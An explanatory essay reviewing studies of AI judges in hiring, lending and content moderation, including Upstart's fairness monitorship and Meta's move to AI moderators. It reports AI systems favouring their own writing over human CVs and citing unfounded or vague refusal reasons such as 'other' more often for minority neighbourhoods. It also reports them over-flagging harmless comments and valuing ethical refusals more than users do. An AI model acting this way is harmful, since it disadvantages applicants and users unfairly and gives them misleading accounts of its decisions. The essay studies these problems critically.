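Many applicants now use AI to write their CVs, and the employer's AI may favour CVs written in its own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became widespread. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every CV, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

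After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to pick their own summary than the human one. GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The smallest model tested showed no such preference.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool had five candidates, each with a human-written and an AI-written summary, and the model picked four of the ten summaries. Depending on the occupation, candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps.

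This preference could be a belief, a shortcut or a value, and each would respond to a different test:

- If the model believes that people with polished summaries do better work, evidence that they don't should remove the preference.
- If it relies on familiar wording instead of weighing the content, an instruction to focus on the content should help.
- If it accepts that both applicants would do the job equally well and still favours its own style, the preference is a value.

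Xu and colleagues ran something close to the second test by telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to judge only its quality. Self-preference fell from 79% to 30% for LLaMA-3.3-70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. A shortcut could therefore plausibly explain much of LLaMA's preference and some of the others'. GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so favouritism towards itself can't fully explain its preference for AI writing over human writing.

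The models may also have been better judges of writing than the adjustments allowed for. To check this, the researchers asked 18 people to compare some of the summaries. Three models usually chose their own version even when these people preferred the human one. But only three people judged each type of comparison. Also, the models saw only the summaries, so their choices may reflect their taste in writing more than whom they would hire.

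Because both summaries described the same person, the study also doesn't show how much extra experience would offset the disadvantage of a human-written summary. It could be a month or five years. An employer could find out by varying the summary's author and the applicant's experience independently.

### Disparities that disappear in the average

Another problem with real hiring tools is that a vendor may serve many employers and report one result for all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, altruism and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database,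 so the employer's choice of staff helped determine which traits counted. If an employer chose its boldest salespeople, the tool would tend to favour bold applicants, whether or not boldness improves sales.

US regulators use a four-fifths rule to screen for possible discrimination. The rule flags a tool that selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. The ratio is 90%, so the tool passed, as it had in the company's own earlier analysis. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the tool failed for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and for Asian applicants in 5.3%. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the tool failed for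 them.

The invented figures below show how this can happen. They build on an example about warehouse and finance jobs in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

| Invented example | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate as a share of higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 83% (passes) |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% (fails) |
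| Both together | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 91% (passes) |

The warehouse job offsets half the gap in the finance job, so the combined figures pass, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, although the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine positions.

The disparities don't show that the tools' values differed from the employers'. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the tools predicted performance. A tool could have failed the four-fifths rule because it measured the wrong traits, because it copied the make-up of the existing staff, or because the groups differed on traits that matter for the job.

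### One tool, many rejections

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant whom its models rate poorly may also have fewer other employers to try. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the overall average, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would predict, however many that was. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, such rejections were about as common as chance would predict.

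One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Models that gave similar weights to the same results would tend to reject the same people. The models weren't identical, though. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Applying more widely would therefore help, but an applicant would need about 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

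*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that a shared algorithm must shut the same people out. In its example, 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Even if every firm ranks the candidates identically, a firm whose favourite has already taken a job will hire the next available person on the list, so 90 people find work. The paper also argues that many different algorithms could exclude members of a group just as thoroughly as one.

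The first argument works best when firms must fill their positions from a limited pool. It applies less well to pymetrics, which recommended applicants who scored above a fixed threshold, so an applicant below the threshold would not be recommended just because a stronger one had found a job elsewhere. Still, the data cover only one vendor's recommendations and don't show how many rejected applicants found work with other employers.

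### Quality and tradeoffs in the hiring studies

None of these studies shows both that an AI judge passed a quality check and that its tradeoffs still differed from people's once knowledge and skill were accounted for:

| Study | Did the AI pass a quality check? | Did its tradeoffs still differ from people's? |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Yes, but only as an interviewer | Not tested, because humans made the decisions |
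| Abril and colleagues | Not tested | Choices differed, partly because of information, but weights are unknown |
| *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* | Not tested against outcomes or people | Unknown, because no people took part |
| Rozado | Not tested | Names affected choices, but there was no human comparison |
| Roy and colleagues | Partly, with results depending on model and format | Unknown, because experts checked the CVs' order but not the weights |
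| Xu and colleagues | Doubtful, since models often overruled human judgments of the writing | Taste in writing differed, but belief and shortcut remain possible |
| Bommasani and colleagues | No measure of accuracy | Disparities by race, but no comparison of weights |

Malt's marketplace would be a good place to fill the gap. Clients and the AI could rate the same invented profiles and estimate how likely each developer was to do the job well. The company could test both sets of estimates on real projects. If the AI predicted success as well as the clients did, but they still ranked developers differently when they agreed on each developer's chances of success, the most likely explanation would be a difference in values.

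## Credit: the same decision for different reasons

Software has made lending decisions without human help for years, and at least one system has passed a demanding quality check. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large US car lender that brought in an automated underwriting system to decide whether to make loans and on what terms. From 2013, each application had an even chance of going to the system or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

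In relative terms, the system's loans made 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans, and 6.8% fewer of its borrowers defaulted. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported profitability of 26.4% for the underwriters. The system's profitability was 2.7 percentage points higher, and its default rate was 1.6 points lower.

### Who gained and who paid

The lender gained most on risky borrowers. According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the system's stayed fairly stable.

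Borrowers paid for part of the gain. The system's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, and still 0.29 points higher after Jansen and colleagues adjusted for credit score, loan size, car, dealer and similar features.

The two kinds of underwriter differed most around a limit in the lender's rules, which restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters favoured loans just below this limit, and made them to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates than the system did. After three years, the system's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

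Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations. Complex loans may be harder for people to assess, which would be a difference in skill. Human underwriters may also have bid low to beat rival lenders to the loan. In that case they gave more weight to winning business and less to profit, which is closer to a difference in values, though their employer would not want them to make that trade-off. Asking underwriters to estimate each applicant's risk of default before they bid would help distinguish the two explanations.

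The study covers only loans that the lender funded, and its profit and default figures don't reveal the system's tradeoff rates.

### One application in two neighbourhoods

We can learn little from a 2013 system about how a language model would do the same job. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had refused. All the applications came from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations.

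The researchers then made a second version of each application, set in a mostly white neighbourhood of the same metropolitan area. They kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same, and changed only the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the wider area. They matched the two neighbourhoods' relative incomes to within 10%.

This produced 8,373 matched pairs. Each model judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models approved or refused each loan and chose their reasons for a refusal from the nine standard categories that US lenders use to report refusals.

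With the basic prompt, three of the four models clearly refused the minority-area version more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, refusing 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white neighbourhoods.

Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. Its refusal rates for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, for example, were 49.8% and 47.5%. But its reasons differed. The table counts how many of the 15 comparisons (three groups in five states) showed a statistically significant disadvantage for the minority-area version:

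| Model | More refusals | More reasons when both versions were refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 12 |

When Mistral refused both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the white one. It cited the catch-all category "other" in 51.3% of the refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those for white ones. An audit of approval rates would probably have found no problem with Mistral.

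### Why the reasons matter

Suppose a bank refuses the freelance translator a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. She can pay off a credit card and apply again, or point out that the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid. If the letter also lists insufficient collateral, she may need a cheaper flat or a bigger deposit. If it lists only "other", she can't tell what to fix or dispute. Two applicants with the same refusal can therefore face very different amounts of work before they try again, even if the listed reasons aren't what determined the model's decision.

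US credit regulation requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Agarwal and colleagues consider giving "other" as a reason, without explanation, to be close to breaking that rule.

Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for the minority-area version in 7 of the 15 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for that version in 13 of the 15, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions.

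These differences may come from assumptions about neighbourhoods, for example that people in one area have worse credit or that homes there are harder to sell. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Adding real credit scores and property valuations would help show whether the models were using the neighbourhood to estimate missing facts or giving weight to the neighbourhood itself.

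### How well the models matched real lenders

The models' reasons also matched poorly with those of the lenders that had refused the applications. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons that the model and the lender shared by the number that either of them gave. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the overlap would be 0.33. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

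For three of the models, the overlap was usually slightly lower for the minority-area version, even though that was the version the lender had seen. So most of the reasons the models added for minority areas were not the lender's.

Some mismatch was inevitable, because the lenders knew things the models didn't, such as credit scores and savings. But the models did badly on decisions too. Lenders had refused all of these applications, yet Llama-3.1-8B would have approved about 45% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. With so much information missing, the study can't show that any of the four models is a competent mortgage underwriter. The human benchmark was also partly automated, because the lenders had put all the applications through automated underwriting systems.

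Real lenders may also give unequal reasons. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential records from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders gave "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. However, the lenders cited collateral less often for applicants of colour, while the models cited it more often for minority areas. This comparison is only suggestive, because the lender analysis used applicants' own race and the model results were for areas.

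Instructions to be fair didn't reliably help. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in refusals fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points when it was told to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose to 14.1 when it was told to act as a fair-lending examiner. When the prompt asked for decisions that complied with US credit discrimination law, Qwen2.5-7B gave minority-area applicants fewer specific reasons and used "other" more often. Across all four models, "other" was significantly more common on the minority-area version in 35 of 60 comparisons with this prompt, up from 20.

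All four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far from the strongest available. The researchers also used a prompt format that three of the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. Larger models could well behave differently, but the result for Mistral is a good reason to check refusal letters as well as refusal rates.

### Whom a model trusts with money

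Models can also disagree about what kind of person deserves a loan. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover, who compared language models with about 1,000 people. In one scenario, the judge decided how much to lend a small business owner. Others involved choosing a babysitter, rating a boss and donating to a charity's founder.

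In more than 43,000 simulated decisions, the models favoured people who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning, as the human participants did. But the models assessed these qualities almost separately, while people tended to form a single overall impression. Age, religion and gender also changed some models' decisions when everything else about the person was identical. Older people often got better treatment, though sometimes worse.

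In some cases, one model rewarded a trait that another penalised. A bank that switched models could therefore change whether a trait counts for or against an applicant, as well as how much it counts. The bank would not learn this from the models' agreement on competence and honesty.

The study is weaker evidence about values. The loans were imaginary, so there were no repayments to show which models were good at choosing borrowers. A model that lends more to older people may simply expect them to repay more reliably.

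### Giving up accuracy to reduce a disparity

Lenders themselves sometimes have to choose between a slightly more accurate model and one that treats groups more equally. US law on disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm from a rule that looks neutral, can force the choice. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three steps. First, someone shows that a lender's model approves one group less often than another. The lender then argues that its business needs the model, typically because of its accuracy. Even if that argument succeeds, the lender can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would also meet its needs.

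Such alternatives are likely to exist because many models, together called the Rashomon set, predict about equally well. But a lender has to look for them. Dai and colleagues found that choosing a model from the set at random gave much less fair results than searching for the fairest one. The set also grows quickly as the lender accepts more error, so accepting slightly less accuracy can add many more options.

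The public reports on Upstart, a US lending platform, show how this works with a real model. Upstart's AI assesses consumer loans using unconventional information, including borrowers' education. In 2020, after two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination, Upstart and the groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

The monitor used a stricter version of the four-fifths rule from hiring. It searched for alternatives whenever a statistically significant gap brought the ratio between two groups' approval rates below 0.90, as it did for Black applicants to Upstart. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two alternatives, both of which would have narrowed the gap:

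| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but at a much higher cost. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor knew they weren't. Model 2 did as well as the existing model at predicting default alone.

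The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore asked the company to apply the same method to future versions.

### The dispute over how much accuracy to give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but not its test of whether an alternative model was accurate enough. Because a model's measured error varies from one sample of borrowers to the next, the monitor allowed an alternative's average error to exceed that of Upstart's model by up to one standard error, which was 10 points. Model 2 passed this test and Model 4 failed.

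Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same samples. Suppose its existing model has errors of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 on five samples, and a fairer model's errors are 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 110, with a standard error of about 7. The fairer model's average of 115 is within one standard error of that, so it passes the monitor's test. But it fails Upstart's test because it did worse on every sample.

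Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. The monitor had some evidence that small differences might not last. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. However, the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the alternative's variables were chosen partly using the later loans.

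Relman Colfax's final *Fair Lending Monitorship* report (2024) sets out each side's wider argument. Upstart argued that it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, so it can't accept losses in accuracy that a traditional bank might. The monitor replied that a fairer model will often do slightly worse on the measure the existing model was built to optimise, so a company that accepts no loss at all will rarely adopt one, and its fairness testing may become "window-dressing". The two sides never agreed, and the monitor acknowledged that a court could side with either.

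Upstart's rule uses a smaller disparity only to choose between equally accurate models. The monitor's rule allows some loss of accuracy, but the limit comes from statistical uncertainty, not from how much a smaller disparity is worth. With 15 samples instead of 5, for instance, the limit would have fallen from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would still have passed, but narrowly.

Neither rule sets a tradeoff rate, such as how many points of error a lender should accept to raise the approval ratio by 0.01. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for Model 2 or Model 4 either, because the monitor withheld the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial secrets.

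### US lending law in December 2026

The monitor's case rested partly on the effects test in federal credit regulation, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now removed. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains the Bureau's argument that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind the regulation, lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. According to Venable, the Bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervising lenders before it published the rule.

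On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule change in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawsuit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. It remains uncertain whether judges will accept the Bureau's reading of the law.

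KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes that the rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Using a close stand-in for race commonly counts as disparate treatment, so a lender whose AI read a neighbourhood's minority share, as the models in the mortgage study did, could still be liable.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Bureau's change affects credit cards, personal loans and most car finance more than home loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers home loans.

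State laws can still prohibit disparate impact, as a new rule in New Jersey does. Mortgage lenders are trying to overturn the rule, arguing that it pushes them towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

A lender choosing between Upstart's existing model and Model 2 today therefore faces legal risks that depend on the state and the type of loan. For a personal loan in a state without its own disparate impact law, federal regulators would no longer press the lender to choose Model 2. Unless the courts restore the effects test, the lender can decide how much profit to give up for a smaller disparity.

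## Content moderation: how harshly to judge, and for what

An online forum bans abusive comments. Its moderators read 100 comments and remove 20. The forum then tries two AI judges on the same 100. The first AI removes the same 20 and another 10. The second AI removes 20, 15 of which the moderators also removed. Each AI agrees with the moderators on 90 of the 100 comments, so "90% agreement" would describe both.

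The first AI is harsher than the moderators, and the forum might correct this by raising its threshold for removal. The second removes as many comments as the moderators do, but different ones. It may penalize swearing more than contempt for a religious group, or it may have misread some comments or judged inconsistently. Changing its threshold would change how many comments it removes, but not how it ranks them.

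### How training labels can make an AI harsh

A moderation system trained on labelled examples can become harsh because of the question its labellers were asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

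One group of participants never saw the rule. They said whether each of three features was present in an item, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of them. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each rule, both groups judged 2,000 images or texts, with 20 people per item.

Both methods apply the same rule, but the one in which people saw only the features reported more violations. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For all four rules, models trained on the feature labels also wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on direct judgements did. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data.

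Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test why this happens, but they suggest that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that a comment counts as obscene. If she is only describing it, she may consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she ticks "obscene" if the chance is above 50%. If she is deciding whether the commenter broke a rule, she may consider a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation. By the same reasoning as for loans, she should report a violation only if the chance is above 67%. She would therefore call the comment obscene but not find that it broke a rule against obscenity. An AI trained on her ticks learns what she believes about the comment, but not her reluctance to accuse people.

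The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The difference remained even when the first group knew what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office. It also mattered little whether the second group judged compliance or violation.

The effect was weakest for the task closest to real moderation. Only 3.5% of forum comments got significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 37.8% of meals. Still, the models trained on feature labels reported more violations in a larger, existing set of comments. All participants came from one online marketplace, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and there seem to be no direct replications. The study also provides little evidence about today's language models, which can read a platform's rule in the prompt instead of learning it from labels.

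### Reading "you" as an insult

Language models can still be much harsher than people. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared them with crowdworkers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. By majority vote, the crowdworkers labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic.

Part of the problem was that Haiku reacted to "you" and similar words. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. In one matched pair, Haiku called a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic when it was worded with "you", but not when it was worded with "they".

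To separate this from general harshness, Yue and Vance adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged only as many comments as the crowd did. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, all seven language models still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as harmless comments with none.

This is probably a failure of skill. Someone could reasonably think an insult aimed at a person is worse than one about an absent stranger, but that view wouldn't make a reading recommendation toxic.

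The error can also distort what a platform learns about its users. People deep in a thread tend to address each other as "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise, but showing Haiku the comment above each reply made the false rise larger.

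A model can agree better with people and still produce a worse result. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the crowd did, its agreement with the crowd was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemma scored 0.26. Yet toxicity rose with depth according to Haiku, but fell according to both Gemma and the crowd.

### Scoring direction and strength

The workshop paper *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) tries to measure separately which moral concerns influence a judge and how strongly. Forty AI judges rated 3,032 social media comments about 50 target groups on a scale from −5 (strongly harmful to the group discussed) to +5 (strongly supportive). People had already rated the same comments for a hate speech dataset.

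Chun scored each comment on six scales based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into basic concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, and then estimated how strongly each concern predicted people's ratings and each AI's ratings for each target group. This is policy capturing with moral concerns as the cues.

Two numbers compare the resulting weights. The direction score rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, and the error measures the typical difference between the AI's weight and the human weight on each concern:

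direction score = ½(1 + cosine)

error = √(sum of squared differences between the weights / 6)

In this invented example, the weights on the other four concerns are zero:

| | Fairness | Purity | Direction score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Purity-minded AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Mild AI | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The mild AI has the same priorities as the human raters but reacts half as strongly, so doubling its weights would fix it. The purity-minded AI has the priorities reversed, and rescaling its weights would not help. One unit of fairness is worth four units of purity to the human raters and a quarter of a unit to this AI. Its direction score of 0.74 can look better than it is, because two sets of weights with nothing in common would still score 0.5.

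Chun was most worried about judges that have a low error but respond to the wrong concerns, because they can look fine in an overall check. Thirteen of the 40 judges looked well aligned for the median target group. Twelve of those 13, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, combined a low error with a poor direction score for at least one group. Among the proprietary models, these failures were concentrated in political groups.

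Twelve of the 13 judges could have failed at least once by chance, because each was tested on 50 groups. If each group carried an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, about 92% of judges would have at least one, which is the share Chun found. Chun's plot marks only seven of these failures among the privately held models, out of roughly 300 or more combinations of model and group. The poster gives no margin of error for any of them, so some may be due to chance.

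### Are the two measures independent?

Chun describes direction and length as the two independent parts of a comparison between sets of weights. That is right, but the error doesn't measure length. If h is the length of the human weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and a is the length of the AI's, then

error² = (h² + a² − 2ha × cosine) / 6

The error formula includes the cosine, so a worse direction increases the error even when the lengths stay the same. In the example, the purity-minded AI's weights have the same length as the human raters', 0.82, so its error of 0.35 comes entirely from direction. Chun's scheme treats error as a measure of strength, and would therefore attribute to the purity-minded AI twice the strength problem of the mild AI, even though only the mild AI reacts too weakly.

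Adjusting how strongly the purity-minded AI reacts could reduce its error only to 0.30. A judge with the wrong direction can have a low error only if both sets of weights are small. If the human weights were 0.08 and 0.02 and the AI's were 0.02 and 0.08, the direction score would still be 0.74, but the error would fall to 0.035.

The failures that worried Chun most therefore tend to occur where neither the people nor the AI responded strongly to any of the six concerns. Direction is also hardest to estimate there, because a small error in a weight of 0.02 can change it a lot. Comparing the lengths of the weight vectors would avoid this problem. The purity-minded AI's vector is as long as the human raters', and the mild AI's is half as long.

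The same problem affects Chun's comparison between people and AI. Chun argues that direction and strength go together in people, who learn both from the same social experience, but are more separable in AI judges, which may learn them in different stages of training. The main evidence is that the error fell by 1.32 for each unit of direction score among individual human raters, but by only 0.27 among AI judges. However, direction explained 76% of the variation in error among the AI judges and 56% among the people, so by that measure the two were more closely linked in AI. Smaller weights could also produce the smaller slope, because shrinking both sets of weights reduces the error whatever their direction.

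Chun acknowledges that the comments were all in English, that the six scales measure the meaning of the text and are not a validated psychological test, and that the human weights reflect one dataset's raters and not a universal moral standard. Chun also presents the idea that direction and strength can be separated as a hypothesis that still needs testing. An AI that misses a coded insult may also seem to care less about fairness when it has only failed to understand the comment.

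### Other evidence that AI has different moral priorities

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models short moral scenarios and compared their judgements with a human baseline. Most models gave relatively more weight to care and fairness than people did, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline, so making models more capable may not bring their priorities closer to people's. Moderating posts is a different task, though, and a model's tradeoffs can change with the task.

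Evidence from stated reasons supports a similar conclusion, but less clearly. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) put 500 moral questions to people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority human answer 88% to 89% of the time. For everyday wrongs, people and models also picked the principles behind their answers from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and respect. The average overlap between a person's picks and a model's was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical picks.

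For comparison, the overlap between two people was only 0.42, while the overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.69. A platform that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it would from a second person. However, Machidon and colleagues don't treat the stated reasons as the causes of the models' answers.

### Whether a refusal is a good answer

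Chatbots also moderate when they refuse a request. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

Pasch separated ethical refusals, such as declining because an answer could cause harm, from technical ones, such as having no access to live data. The table shows how much each kind of refusal reduced an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length and similarity to the request:

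| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal | Ethical penalty as a multiple of technical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | −32 points | −20 points | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | −12 points | −20 points | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 points | −29 points | 0.8 |

The results for technical refusals help rule out a general difference in severity. If GPT-4o were just more lenient than users toward unhelpful answers, it should have judged both kinds of refusal less harshly, but it judged technical refusals almost exactly as users did. Llama was more lenient than users toward ethical refusals and harsher toward technical ones. Both models judged technical refusals more harshly than ethical ones, while users did the opposite.

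Users also declared ties more often than the models did, which could distort the comparison. But even without ties, the models favored ethical refusals more than users did. Ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. The rates for technical refusals were closer, at 26% with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama.

This is better evidence of different priorities than an overall agreement score, but the human standard is unusual because the users were judging refusals of their own requests. A professional moderator, or a parent whose child uses the chatbot, might side with the models. Pasch takes no position on who is right. Pasch suspects that safety training taught the models to favour ethical refusals, but didn't observe that training.

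The models may also have judged the requests more dangerous than users did, which would be a difference in belief. Asking both the models and users how likely each request was to cause harm would help to settle this. Both models are old, so newer ones may judge refusals differently.

### Meta's move from moderators to AI

These differences matter more as AI takes over moderation. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would rely more on AI and less on outside moderators from firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was handling about half of the review work. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a target of 90% by the end of the year, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* described a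 target of more than 90% for some types of content. Both articles drew on Financial Times reporting.

Meta's own figures suggest that the AI passed a quality check. In March, Meta (2026) announced that in early tests its new systems had caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. In November, it said that on average the systems found 10% more violations than people and made 13% fewer mistakes when enforcing its rules (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

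If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, harshness alone can't explain these results, because a lower threshold would also have removed more harmless posts. The AI is therefore probably better than the moderators at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. But the figures don't show where its threshold is, because a more skilled judge can improve on both figures whether it is more or less willing than the moderators to risk a wrongful removal.

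They also don't show which rules the AI enforces most strictly. Both AIs in this invented example would match Meta's November figures:

| | Human moderators | AI with similar priorities | AI with different priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment found | 500 | 550 | 350 |
| Prohibited nudity found | 500 | 550 | 750 |
| Posts wrongly removed as harassment | 50 | 44 | 20 |
| Posts wrongly removed as nudity | 50 | 43 | 67 |
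| Total violations found | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Total wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 87 |

The AI in the last column is more lenient than the moderators about harassment and harsher about nudity. Someone who gets abusive messages and a photographer whose work includes nudes would both be worse off with it, but Meta could truthfully report the same improvement. Meta said in March that its written rules weren't changing, but a list of banned content doesn't determine how sure a judge must be before removing each kind.

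The totals may also not show differences in the AI's skill across posts. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. Those complaints and Meta's averages could both be accurate if the AI does much better on common, clear violations and worse on a smaller number of difficult posts. Meta rejected the claim that its moderation doesn't work.

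Appeals might reveal more, depending on who decides them. In March, Meta said people would still play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. Meta gave no figure for successful appeals in its March announcement or its November statement.

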